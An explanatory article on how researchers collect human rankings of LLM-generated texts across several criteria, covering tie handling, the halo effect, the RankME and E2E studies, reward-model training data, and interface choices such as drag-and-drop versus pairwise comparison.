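# Ranking LLM-Generated Texts on Several Criteria: Protocols, Agreement and Bias in Human Evaluation

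## What a ranking study asks of its raters

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write summaries, reports and research plans. Most of this writing has no answer key for a computer to mark it against, so researchers ask people to judge it, a practice called human evaluation. One method is ranking, in which each person puts several texts on the same subject in order from best to worst, often separately for each quality being studied, such as accuracy or clarity.

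In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) built a system in which several AI agents argue over a research topic until they have a written proposal, and compared it with three earlier idea generators on 100 topics. Two language models did most of the judging. To check them, the team asked two researchers in natural language processing to judge the proposals for ten topics they knew well. For each topic, a web page showed four proposals side by side, labeled A to D. The page hid which system had written each proposal and randomized their order for each topic and person. Each researcher then filled in five text boxes, one each for novelty, significance, feasibility, clarity and expected effectiveness. An entry such as B > A = C > D means that B is best, A and C are equally good, and D is worst. A topic counted as done only when all five boxes held a ranking.

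Over the 100 topics, the four systems' proposals averaged 931, 1,297, 2,175 and 3,274 words, so a typical topic meant reading close to 7,700 words and then sorting the same four texts five times. The two researchers were also told to answer each of the five questions separately, so they were not to mark a proposal down on feasibility because it was unoriginal, for example, or up on novelty because it was well written.

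*Raters* are the people who judge the texts; many papers call them annotators, labelers or graders. A *criterion* is one named quality they judge, such as feasibility. A *set* is the group of texts that answer one prompt and that a rater judges together. In a *list ranking*, the rater puts a whole set in order, whether by typing letters into a box or by dragging the texts up and down a screen.

Raters can also judge texts without ranking a full list. In a *pairwise comparison*, the rater sees two texts and picks the better one. In a *best-worst choice*, the rater names only the best and the worst text of a set. A *rating* is a score on a scale, such as 1 to 5, given with or without other texts in view. In *RAVEL* (2026), for instance, the same person scored all nine texts that different models had written for an instruction. List rankings are the rarest of these formats in recent research.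 In *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), Mei, Hsu and colleagues read 284 conference papers on long-form text generation and found pairwise comparison in 22% of them, Likert scales (graded answers, typically from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree") in another 22%, and rankings in 3%.

A *tie* is a verdict that two texts are equally good on the criterion. Raters differ greatly in how readily they give one. In the study by Ma and colleagues, one of the two researchers declared a tie in 30% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the criterion, while the other researcher and both automatic judges never exceeded 17%. The same equals sign can record that a rater looked closely and found the texts equally good, or that the rater did not think the difference worth recording.

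### Where the practice came from

Researchers ranked machine-written text well before chatbots existed, starting with machine translation. An influential case outside translation is the E2E NLG Challenge, a competition that a group at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh ran in the late 2010s. Each competing system received a short list of facts about a restaurant and had to turn it into a sentence or two. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019) describes how the organisers judged the 20 main entries and their own baseline system. They used computer measures that count the words a text shares with a human-written reference. These were cheap, but earlier studies had found that they reflect human judgment only weakly, so the organisers also hired crowd workers online. The correlation between the workers' judgments and the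 computer measures was below 0.2, consistent with the earlier studies.

Sorting 21 nearly identical sentences would be impractical, so each worker saw five outputs, drawn at random from the systems and all based on the same facts, and ranked them from best to worst with ties permitted. Quality and naturalness were separate tasks. Workers saw the restaurant facts next to the sentences when ranking quality, but for naturalness they saw only the sentences and had to say whether a native speaker could have produced them.

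Ranking is efficient because each ranking of five texts yields ten pairwise comparisons. The 2,979 rankings for quality produced 29,790 pairs, and the 4,239 rankings for naturalness produced 42,390. The whole exercise took 235 hours and cost 314 dollars.

The texts have grown longer since then. The E2E systems averaged between 16 and 31 words per output. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI asked experienced professionals to rank reports, spreadsheets and slide decks from their own occupations, and each comparison took over an hour on average. The raters' task is still much the same as it was for the restaurant sentences, but they now have far more to read and keep in mind before answering.

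### What an order leaves out

A ranking gives the order of the texts but not the distance between them. In the E2E data, workers expressed their rankings through numbers, and Dušek and colleagues print some of them. One worker gave five sentences about a coffee shop called Cotto the scores 100, 97, 85, 85 and 82. Another set, about a coffee shop called Clowns, received 100, 100, 70, 50 and 20. The same system came last in both sets. It had called each coffee shop a pub, and for Clowns it had also left out the customer rating. Two people may use such a scale differently, so 82 and 20 are not strictly comparable, but the worker in the first case saw a near miss and the worker in the second saw a failure. The organisers' final calculation used only the order, so it did not reflect this difference.

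This loss matters when a researcher adds up results over many prompts. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with two models and three prompts. Model B is better by 0.2 points on each of two prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on the third, an advantage worth 100 points. B is ahead two to one if we count wins. Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no training procedure that uses only such better-or-worse judgments can pick the most preferred model in every case. The theorem shows that order alone can mislead, but not how often it does.

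To address this, they asked five raters how much they would pay to swap the worse answer for the better one. They collected over 25,000 sums, and the raters reported that naming a price made each judgment roughly 6% to 10% slower. No money changed hands, so the sums show only what raters said they would pay. Still, a model trained on the sums predicted the size of preferences in new data with about 56% less squared error than one trained only on choices, which suggests that raters can meaningfully judge how much better one answer is than another.

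The other gap is that a ranking doesn't show whether the texts are acceptable. Four ranked texts may all be unusable or all be good. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, a study from November 2026, gives an idea of how often raters find every option bad. Its voters compared two models' answers and could choose "both are bad" as well as an ordinary tie. They chose "both are bad" in 17.0% of votes and a tie in 18.7%. Without the "both are bad" option, the dissatisfied voters would have had to pick a winner or call a tie, and their dissatisfaction would not have been recorded.

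Patwardhan and colleagues took work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human professional's version and asked other experts how bad it was. The most common answer was "acceptable but subpar", meaning that a client could have used it. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in another 23% the new expert thought the model's version was better. The original rankings had counted all of these as losses, so a researcher who needs to know whether a text is fit for use has to ask that separately, for instance with a yes-or-no question after the ranking.

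### What the rankings are for

Most ranking studies are done to compare systems, train a model, or check an automatic judge. The same rankings can be used for all three purposes, but the data requirements differ.

A study that compares systems uses individual texts as samples to estimate which system would win on new prompts. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) defines *p* as the probability that a random rater, given a random prompt, prefers model B to model A. If the models are equally good, *p* is one half, so to find a difference the study has to show that *p* is not one half. This requires many prompts and several raters. In *GDPval*, each model attempted each of 220 tasks three times and three experts judged every attempt, which gives 1,980 comparisons per model. Ties are awkward in this setting, and *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* discards them. It describes the result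 as a best case, since every remaining judgment favors one of the models. Dropping both the ties and the "both are bad" votes from the November 2026 data would remove more than a third of the total.

Training makes different demands. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, developers first fit a scoring program, the reward model, to raters' choices, and then adjust the language model so that it earns high scores. The fitting usually assumes that the chance of a rater preferring text A to text B depends only on the difference between their scores, *r*(A) and *r*(B):

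P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points raises the chance to 88%. Whitfill and Slocum object that this treats how often raters prefer a text as a measure of how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the formula assigns both improvements about the same value. Real training data also tend to contain only one judgment per pair, which is too few to work out a frequency.

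Whether the two texts in a pair are good or bad seems to matter less for training than how much they differ. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) trained two models on 2,000 pairs of high-quality texts and, separately, on 2,000 pairs of low-quality ones. The high-quality pairs gave slightly better results with one model and slightly worse results with the other, and the size of the difference within a pair had a stronger effect than the quality of the texts. A ranking that doesn't show whether the texts are good enough is therefore less of a problem for training than for deciding whether to publish them.

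To check an automatic judge, a study needs people to rate the same texts as the program on the same criteria, preferably with the same instructions. It needs at least two people per text so that the program's agreement with people can be compared with their agreement with each other. In *GDPval*, an automatic grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. In *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026), software engineers and three model graders decided whether coding work met each item on a checklist. Each model grader agreed with an engineer on 85% to 86% of the verdicts, about as often as two engineers agreed with each other.

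Ma and colleagues had two researchers rank sets of four proposals to compare human verdicts with those of automatic judges. Each ranking gives six pairwise outcomes, but the comparison used only the three that involved the team's own system. The researchers gave the same verdict in 44% of cases and preferred opposite proposals in only 10%. In the rest, one saw a tie and the other did not. Reporting the 44% alone would therefore make them seem to disagree far more than they did.

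### Four texts, three raters, two criteria

In a small invented example, three raters read the same four answers to a question, A, B, C and D, and rank them without ties, first for accuracy and then for fluency.

| Rater | Accuracy, best to worst | Fluency, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | D, A, B, C |
| 2 | B, A, C, D | D, B, A, C |
| 3 | A, C, B, D | A, D, C, B |

All three raters ranked D last for accuracy, but two ranked it first for fluency and the third ranked it second. The rankings don't show whether D has one more wrong date than C or is wrong throughout. They also don't show whether A, which two raters ranked first for accuracy, is free of errors. How closely the raters agree and which answer wins when the six rankings are combined both depend on the measures the researcher chooses.

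Text D resembles the output of Sheff2, the E2E challenge system that turned coffee shops into pubs. Sheff2 ranked first of 21 systems for naturalness but was in the bottom group of two for quality. Its sentences were short and smooth, but in a separate check by human raters, only 26% of them conveyed the restaurant facts completely and without additions. The workers who judged naturalness were not shown the facts, so they could not have known that anything was missing.

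## Choosing the criteria and keeping them apart

The E2E organisers kept naturalness apart from quality by setting a separate task for each and showing workers different material in each task. A cheaper method is to put several criteria on one screen and ask raters to judge each independently, as Ma and colleagues did with their five text boxes. How well this works depends on whether the criteria have distinct definitions and whether raters can keep them apart while reading.

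### Turning a quality into a question

In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues asked 20 people to judge short answers that four models had written from the same passage. The study used up to ten criteria, with four narrower ones under each of "honesty" and "comprehensibility". All ten had written definitions, but 45% of the participants said in interviews that they had trouble deciding whether a text was honest. They associated honesty with emotion, or felt they would need to know what the author had intended. They also struggled to tell readability from fluency and comprehensibility from understandability, and they described such criteria as circular.

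Some of the trouble came from the definitions. The definition of comprehensibility just listed the four narrower criteria. The definition of answer relevancy, taken from a software company's documentation, concerned how relevant the supplied passage was to the question. All the answers shared that passage and nearly the same question, so a rater who took the definition literally could not use it to tell the answers apart.

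Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, wrote more usable criteria for a study of chatbot answers. Raters marked each of ten kinds of error as present or absent. For factuality, they had to say whether the answer was factually wrong "regardless of what the request said", and to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Under the instructions, an answer that is correct but off the subject should pass on factuality and fail on relevance, and a poor attempt at a reasonable request does not count as a refusal.

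A criterion therefore needs a definition, a note on what does not count, an example at each end of the scale, and a decision about what the rater must be shown. The table below provides these for two criteria, using invented sentences about a cheap riverside coffee shop called the Lantern.

| | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Every claim agrees with the facts supplied | A native speaker could have written it |
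| Does not count | Clumsy wording, missing facts | Wrong facts, missing facts |
| Good example | "The Lantern it is coffee shop, cheap, by river." | "The Lantern is a cheap pub by the river." |
| Bad example | "The Lantern is a cheap pub by the river." | "The Lantern it is coffee shop, cheap, by river." |
| Rater must see | The text and the facts | Only the text |

Both columns use the same two sentences but in reverse order, so the examples show raters that a smooth sentence can be inaccurate. Neither criterion covers missing facts, so researchers who want to measure them need a third criterion, completeness.

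Some cases will still fall on the boundary. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which workers had to answer the question "Is there a dog in this image?" and wanted to know whether a toy dog, a wolf, or a dog half out of the frame counted. The remedy was to have some workers collect ambiguous cases, settle a few of them, and add those to the instructions before the real work began. For accuracy and completeness, Elangovan and colleagues also recommend splitting a text into single facts and having raters check each one. This doesn't work for coherence, which is a property of the whole text.

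### The halo effect

Even with clear definitions, a rater's opinion of one quality can color the judgment of another. This is the halo effect, and one of the first descriptions of it concerned writing. In 1907 a researcher named Wells noticed that ratings of separate literary traits in American authors drifted toward the author's general merit. Kim, in *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect in L2 writing* (2020), sets out three explanations from later research:

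- The rater forms an overall impression and lets it decide the rest. An overall question at the top of the form makes this worse.
- One striking quality, such as very good or very bad grammar, spills over onto the others.
- The rater can't tell the criteria apart, because the definitions are vague or the rater lacks training.

Better definitions help mainly with the last of these. Kim tested whether the order of the criteria affects spillover. Eleven newly trained raters scored 30 essays by learners of English for content, organization, vocabulary and language use. The halo effect across the group was about equally large when the criteria came in the standard order and in reverse, but smaller when they came in random order. The study is small, but shuffling the criteria takes no extra effort.

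If a study only needs to know which text is best overall, scores with a halo can be more reliable than scores without one, because they all lean toward the rater's general impression. The halo is a problem when the study needs to measure each criterion separately. A researcher who wants to know whether a model's weakness is accuracy or style learns little from five scores that all reflect the same opinion.

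Hosking and colleagues found a halo effect while checking whether their raters were paying attention. They had included answers that a model had written to a different prompt. Raters gave these a lower overall score than the other answer on the screen over 97% of the time, and rightly marked them down for relevance. But they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither depends on the prompt. Marks for repetition, refusal and formatting did not get worse. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters decided early on that the answer was bad and then expected to find errors in it. Some raters may instead have misread the factuality criterion and marked down a correct bread recipe because the question was about gin. The instructions ruled out that reading, but some raters may not have followed them.

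### RankME: the same criteria together and apart

The best-known test of judging criteria separately is *RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018), by the researchers who reported the E2E results. It took the first 100 outputs from each of three E2E systems, TGen, Slug2Slug and Sheffield NLP, and had three crowd workers judge every output on three criteria. Informativeness was whether the sentence gave all the useful information in the source facts, and naturalness was whether a native speaker could have produced it. Quality was an overall judgment that covered grammar, fluency, adequacy and "other important factors".

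Workers answered in one of three ways:

- On a Likert scale, they gave each sentence one of six grades.
- In plain magnitude estimation, they compared it with a reference sentence that had a fixed number. A sentence twice as good got twice the number, and one half as good got half.
- In RankME, the new method, they gave numbers in the same way but for all the competing sentences relative to one another, so the numbers also formed a ranking.

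Each method was tested in two setups. In the first, workers saw the source facts and judged all three criteria in a single task. In the second, workers judged each criterion in a separate task, and those judging naturalness did not see the facts.

When workers judged all the criteria together, naturalness and quality correlated at 0.54 on the Likert scale, 0.44 with magnitude estimation and 0.28 with RankME. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall in step, and 0 means they are unrelated. When workers judged the criteria in separate tasks, all three correlations fell to about zero (−0.01, −0.03 and −0.04).

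The correlation between informativeness and quality rose instead when the tasks were separated, from 0.48 to 0.71 with magnitude estimation, from 0.55 to 0.74 with RankME, and from nothing to 0.54 on the Likert scale. Novikova and colleagues attribute the strong correlation to workers seeing the source facts in both tasks. The wording must also contribute, since the quality question mentions adequacy, another word for informativeness. However, the question also mentions fluency, and quality did not correlate with naturalness once the tasks were separate.

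Separate tasks also made workers agree more with one another. The table gives the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters give identical scores and near 0 when their scores are unrelated.

| Method | Criterion | Judged together | Judged separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likert | Naturalness | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Likert | Quality | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| Likert | Informativeness | 0.93 | 0.78 |
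| Magnitude estimation | Naturalness | −0.03 | 0.27 |
| Magnitude estimation | Quality | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Magnitude estimation | Informativeness | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| RankME | Naturalness | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| RankME | Quality | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| RankME | Informativeness | 0.72 | 0.82 |

Agreement rose in eight of the nine rows. The exception was informativeness on the Likert scale, where workers already agreed almost perfectly when they judged all three criteria together. The gains were largest for quality, the vaguest of the three.

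Put side by side, the two sets of figures say more about the halo than either does alone. If raters' errors on two criteria are unrelated, noise in the scores limits how strongly the criteria can correlate:

largest possible correlation = √(agreement on the first × agreement on the second)

When naturalness and quality were judged together on the Likert scale, the limit is √(0.07 × 0.02), or about 0.04, but the actual correlation was 0.54. The agreement figures are rough estimates, but the gap is far too wide for the texts to explain. Workers did not agree on which sentences were natural or good, yet a worker who scored a sentence high on one criterion tended to score it high on the other. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but so would a habit of giving everything high or low marks. For RankME with separate tasks, the limit is about 0.53 and the actual correlation was −0.04, so noise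 alone can't explain the lack of correlation there.

In the study, workers who judged naturalness separately were also no longer shown the source facts, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. Hiding the facts may have helped as much as splitting the tasks. Splitting the tasks without hiding the facts may therefore bring a smaller benefit.

Novikova and colleagues then compared the systems using the separate tasks. Only RankME clearly ordered them by quality, with Slug2Slug first, TGen second and Sheffield NLP third. Magnitude estimation gave the same order for informativeness, where RankME could not separate the top two. Neither method found a reliable difference between the systems on naturalness. TrueSkill, a simpler calculation that uses only wins, losses and ties, produced the same orders as the full RankME scores on all three criteria.

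Workers also ticked boxes for information that a sentence had added or left out. Slug2Slug came first on added information and TGen on missing information, a difference that a single informativeness score would have hidden.

### One screen or several passes

Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, repeated the comparison without hiding anything from raters. They paid crowd workers to write 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles, and other workers to score them from 1 to 5 for coherence, organization, writing style, readability and overall quality. Each scoring task covered either one criterion, with each criterion on a different day, or all five on one screen in shuffled order.

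Average scores hardly changed when the criteria were on one screen, but a worker's scores for the same text differed less from one criterion to the next. The variance (a measure of spread) across the criteria was 37% lower for reviews and 28% lower for profiles. A halo effect doesn't explain all of this drop. Workers also used the extreme grades less on the single screen, which lowered the variance between texts by 21% for reviews and 11% for profiles. And a worker who scores coherence and readability on different days may be in a different mood each time, which adds variance unrelated to the text. But the variance across criteria fell more than the variance between texts, so a halo effect is still the most likely explanation for part of the drop.

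Workers earned 2 cents for one criterion and 5 cents for all five on one screen, so separate tasks cost twice as much per text. The difference could be greater for long texts, because most of the work is reading. The four research proposals in a typical set from Ma and colleagues ran to about 7,700 words, or around half an hour of reading at 250 words a minute. Reading each set once for each of five criteria would take about two and a half hours.

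Both direct comparisons used short texts, and more recent work has not settled the question for human raters. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements only on automatic judges. Splitting the criteria made these judges slightly worse when they also had to give reasons, and otherwise made almost no difference. The human raters always judged all five criteria on one screen.

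For short texts, separate tasks are worth paying for. For long ones, a reasonable compromise is to separate only the criteria that need different material. One group of raters would judge fluency from the text alone, and another would judge accuracy and completeness with the sources open and the texts in shuffled order. Nobody would read the same text twice, and the accuracy raters would not be asked about style. Ito and Kashima also offer a statistical correction for scores collected on a single screen, which estimates each rater's overall impression of a text and adjusts for it. The correction made results more accurate in their experiments, but it works on ratings and would need adapting for rankings.

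### Where to put the overall question

Many studies ask for an overall rating as well as ratings on separate criteria. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from two groups. One group rated each answer from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. The other checked for the ten kinds of error before giving an overall score. The second group's overall scores almost always correlated more strongly with the errors than the first group's did. Hosking and colleagues call this priming, meaning that using the checklist influenced what raters considered important. The comparison may slightly overstate priming, because each rater in the second group supplied both the error marks and the overall score, so a halo effect could also have strengthened the correlation.

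Checking for errors first also changed which model won. The first group rated Falcon 40B above MPT 30B, by 3.79 to 3.76. In the second group, MPT led by 3.77 to 3.66, and the reference texts that came with the prompts fell from third place to last of five. Raters had found more errors of relevance and consistency in Falcon's answers than in MPT's. The gaps are small and could be partly chance, but moving a question could change the result of a study that reports only the winner.

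Hosking and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the first group's overall scores from the errors other raters had marked, to find out what unprompted raters care about. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors, and misrepresenting what the request said (often called unfaithfulness), had much less weight. Four kinds of error had no weight, but these were so rare, at under 1% of answers, that the formula could hardly have shown an effect.

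Factual errors may have a low weight because people don't notice them, rather than because they don't mind them. In a second experiment, the three researchers checked some of the answers themselves and found factual errors in about 20% of the ordinary ones, while crowd workers had marked errors in 4%. The workers missed even more errors when the wording was confident. Either way, an overall score can't replace a separate check of accuracy.

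An overall score is still useful for other purposes. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), raters compared outputs of known quality levels, such as excellent and good, and chose the better one as their overall preference 66.9% of the time.

Where to ask for the overall score depends on its purpose. If it should reflect what users would say unprompted, the question should go to different raters who never see the criteria. If it should sum up the criteria, the question belongs at the end, where Mikhailov and colleagues put it. Asking it before the criteria is the worst choice, because raters then have an overall judgment to justify when they score the criteria.

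### How many criteria

Each added criterion takes raters more time, and they may only repeat a judgment they already made on another criterion. *QGEval* (2024), a study of computer-written questions, tested whether its seven criteria were distinct. Correlations between pairs of criteria ran from 0.04 to 0.67, and those among fluency, clarity and conciseness were relatively high. The study kept all seven because most of them differed measurably. A ranking study with long texts might do better to merge fluency, clarity and conciseness.

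A criterion can also be distinct and still useless because the texts don't differ on it. The raters in *PRIMEAPE* compared 2,205 pairs of chatbot answers, and the share of ties shows how much each criterion had to offer:

| Criterion | Ties |
|---|---|
| Safety | 94.6% |
| Truthfulness | 72.4% |
| Relevance | 42.7% |
| Naturalness | 38.4% |
| Overall quality | 13.8% |

The raters wrote two or three sentences to explain every verdict. More than 2,000 of these explanations were about safety, and nearly all of them explained a tie. With ordinary prompts, a yes-or-no question about harm would have worked just as well. Truthfulness is harder to drop as a criterion, because a tie can also mean that the rater missed errors.

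Raters called 95.1% of French pairs a tie on naturalness, but only 2.5% of Hindi pairs. They were asked which answer was "more human-like", with no guidance except to consider flow and tone. The answers in the two languages may have differed that much, but it is at least as likely that the French and Hindi raters understood the question differently. There is no way to tell from the study, because only one person labeled each pair.

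Researchers can catch most of these problems before the main study by piloting a few sets. If raters tie on nearly everything, or if nobody can describe a text that would do well on one criterion and badly on a similar one, the study probably has one criterion too many. How much weight to give each remaining criterion in the final result is a separate decision.

### Halo, or texts that are good throughout

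Criteria can correlate even when raters judge each one separately. A capable model may write texts that are both more accurate and clearer than a weak model's, and honest raters will then rank them in the same order on both criteria. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers preferred model-improved versions of scientific texts to the human originals, most strongly for clarity and excitement. They also slightly preferred them for authenticity, which the model had not been directly asked to improve. The correlation alone can't show whether readers were generous about authenticity because they liked the clearer text, or whether the rewriting made the text sound more sincere.

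Comparing groups of raters on the same texts is one way to test whether correlations between criteria come from the texts or the raters. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) made this comparison for written arguments. In debates, the crowd's average scores on different criteria correlated at 0.83 to 0.96, while the experts' scores correlated less strongly. Both groups rated the same arguments, so the extra correlation must come from the raters or from how the scores were averaged. Averaging over more people reduces noise, which by itself raises correlations, so the groups should be the same size.

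A study with several raters per text can run a similar check on its own data by comparing each rater's accuracy ranking with the same rater's fluency ranking and with other raters' fluency rankings. Only the first comparison can reflect a halo effect. In the invented example with answers A to D, accuracy and fluency rankings from the same rater put 10 of 18 pairs in the same order (56%), while rankings from different raters did so for 12 of 36 (33%). Three raters and four texts are too few to prove anything, but a similar gap in a full study would suggest that raters let their impression on one criterion affect their ranking on the other. Rankings suit this check better than ratings because a rater's tendency to score everything high can't inflate the result.

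Another check uses texts that are good on one criterion and bad on others, where a halo effect does the most harm. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (Li and Chaturvedi, 2026) presents such a test for automatic judges. For each criterion, it groups texts by whether their reference scores on the other criteria are similar to or different from their score on that one, then measures how well the judge matches the reference in each group. A large gap between the groups means that the other criteria are influencing the judge's scores. The same calculation would work for human raters, provided the reference scores come from experts who judged each criterion separately, since otherwise the reference scores may also have a halo effect.

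The most direct test is to change one thing and keep the rest constant. *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of how people and AI models judge literary style, switched the labels identifying texts as written by a human or an AI. On most criteria, including naturalness of voice and fit with the genre, judges favored texts labeled as human. The labels had less effect on judgments of clarity and novelty.

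To test whether fluency affects accuracy rankings, a researcher can take a few texts from the study and make their wording clumsy without changing any facts. Some raters get the original in their sets, and others get the clumsy version. If the clumsy versions consistently rank lower on accuracy, the wording is responsible.

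## Choosing between drag-and-drop ranking, pairwise comparison and other formats

Once researchers have settled the criteria, they have to choose between list rankings, pairwise comparisons, best-worst choices and ratings. These formats take different amounts of time and can produce different results from the same opinions.

### Counting the decisions

A set of *n* texts contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. One list ranking orders every pair, so a rater who judges four texts on five criteria makes either five list rankings or 30 pairwise choices.

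A best-worst choice determines the order of most pairs in a small set. With four texts, it places the best above the other three and the worst below the other three. These comparisons count the best-worst pair twice, so the choice orders five of the six pairs, leaving only the two middle texts unordered. For *n* texts, it orders 2*n* − 3 pairs, and their share of all pairs shrinks quickly as the set grows.

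| Texts in the set | Pairs | Pairs settled by one best-worst choice | Texts to read if the rater rereads for every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| 5 | 10 | 7 | 20 |
| 9 | 36 | 15 | 72 |
| 13 | 78 | 23 | 156 |

The last column matters most for long texts. If raters compared the four research proposals in a set from Ma and colleagues in pairs, each proposal would appear three times, and rereading everything would take about an hour and a half instead of half an hour. Most raters would skim a proposal the second and third time and rely on their memory of it for the comparison.

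Raters don't have to see every pair. If they never contradicted themselves, a program could use their earlier answers to pick each new pair, as a sorting algorithm does, and put four texts in order with at most five choices. Thirteen texts have about 6.2 billion possible orders, and each choice rules out half of the remaining orders at best, so the program may need 33 choices or more, compared with 78 to cover every pair. But because the program skips every pair whose answer it can infer, one careless choice can put a text in the wrong place without leaving any sign in the data.

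A list ranking also contains less information than the number of pairs suggests, because one serious error may make a text lose all its pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in the training of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI had raters rank between four and nine answers at a time, which gives up to 36 pairs per prompt. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from different prompts together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, learning the training examples too closely and doing worse on new ones. Processing all the pairs from each prompt together solved the problem. For the same reason, when comparing systems, 36 pairs from one ranking are much weaker evidence than 36 pairs from 36 different prompts.

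### Dragging thirteen texts into order

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, asked people to rank unusually large sets, so that they could compare human preferences with those of language models acting as judges. They recruited six workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers first practiced on five sets of five short texts, and the researchers checked their submissions before admitting them. The main task had 50 sets, each with a question, a reference answer and thirteen answers by different models. For each set, a worker did the following:

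1. Read all thirteen answers, which the page showed as a stack.
2. Dragged the best answer to the top, the next best below it, and so on down to the worst, swapping answers where needed.
3. Dragged a black bar to just above the answers that were irrelevant or unreasonable, or to the very bottom if all thirteen were acceptable.
4. Went on to the next set.

The worker places the bar with one extra movement, and its position shows how many answers they considered good enough. Two workers who rank the answers in the same order can still place the bar differently.

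The order itself is harder to interpret, because it combines two criteria. Workers had to consider both whether an answer was fluent and reasonable and whether it matched the reference. The instructions did not say which should count for more when a fluent answer contradicted the reference. HumanSignal's current drag-and-drop template, *LLM Ranker*, likewise comes with a sample instruction to rank answers by relevance and perceived bias together. Ouyang and colleagues also combined two criteria in a task about toxic text, but they told raters to prioritize differences in toxicity if all the outputs were plausible continuations of the input.

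Workers took 5.8 minutes per set on average, or nearly five hours each for all 50. Koo and colleagues divided the work into five rounds of 5, 10, 10, 13 and 12 sets to avoid overwhelming them. Each ranking implies 78 pairwise outcomes, so the workers spent about 4.5 seconds per pair, including reading time, and can't have considered most pairs individually.

Researchers accept this because implied pairs cost less than actual pairwise choices. Workers earned about $1.05 per set, which is 1.3 cents per implied pair, or roughly 2 cents with the smallest bonuses. In a separate part of the project, other workers earned $2.50 for 30 actual pairwise choices, or about 8 cents per choice. The comparison is rough because the two groups met different entry requirements.

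Koo and colleagues call the workers' agreement "fairly subpar" and suggest that ranking so many texts at once made the task more complex and may have lowered the quality of the answers. Their agreement measure also put 86% of its weight on the top five places, where they expected workers to put the best texts. This weighting is sensible for a long list, but it leaves little evidence about how carefully workers ordered the middle. Survey researchers have long found that the effort of ranking grows faster than the length of the list, so a study that needs a reliable order from top to bottom should use smaller sets.

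### Rating each text before ranking

The InstructGPT raters, a team of about 40 contractors, rated each answer separately before ranking them all. They gave each one an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. A second screen then showed all the answers together, and the raters sorted them into a row of places from best to worst. Several answers could share a place, and the interface encouraged ties between answers of similar quality.

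This arrangement helps with longer texts because raters have read and thought about every text before they start comparing, so they mainly have to put in order opinions they already have. The scores also show whether the top text is good or only the best of a bad set. Researchers can also compare the scores with the ranking to find inconsistencies. A rater who gives A a 6 and B a 4, then ranks B above A, has either changed their mind or made a mistake.

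This design takes extra time, and the scores may influence the ranking. The overall score also appeared above the yes-or-no questions. A study that borrows this design should move the overall score to the end to limit the halo effect.

### Dragging, typing and clicking

Raters usually enter a ranking by dragging items into order or by typing a number beside each one. *Drag-and-Drop Versus Numeric Entry Options* (Genter, García Trejo and Nichols, 2022) compared the two methods in Qualtrics, a common survey program. Survey items are often only a few words long, so entering answers can be much of the work. With model-written texts, raters spend most of their time reading, so errors and accessibility are better reasons than speed to prefer one method.

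Typing ranks allows more kinds of error than dragging items into order. A rater who enters 1, 2, 2 and 4 may mean a tie or may have made a mistake, and one who enters 1, 2, 4 and 5 has skipped a place. Dragging prevents both errors, but it also prevents ties unless the tool supports them. The *Ranking / Drag-and-Drop* documentation for Potato, a free annotation program, lists ties as off by default, so a researcher who wants them has to turn them on.

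Dragging works badly on phones. According to its *Drag & Drop Ranking* page, the survey program Alchemer has respondents on mobile devices click the options in order of preference instead. A study that allows phones may therefore use two methods without the researcher noticing, so it should record the device. People who rely on a keyboard alone or on a screen reader can't operate Qualtrics's drag-and-drop question, according to a 2019 accessibility guide from the University of Colorado Boulder.

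The same guide points out that when a list starts in some order, Qualtrics's data do not distinguish a person who skipped the question from one who agreed with the starting order. A rater who clicks straight through would therefore appear to have ranked the texts. The InstructGPT screen avoids this by starting with the texts in a separate area and the rank positions empty. Randomizing the starting order is also necessary, but by itself it only turns skipped answers into random rankings.

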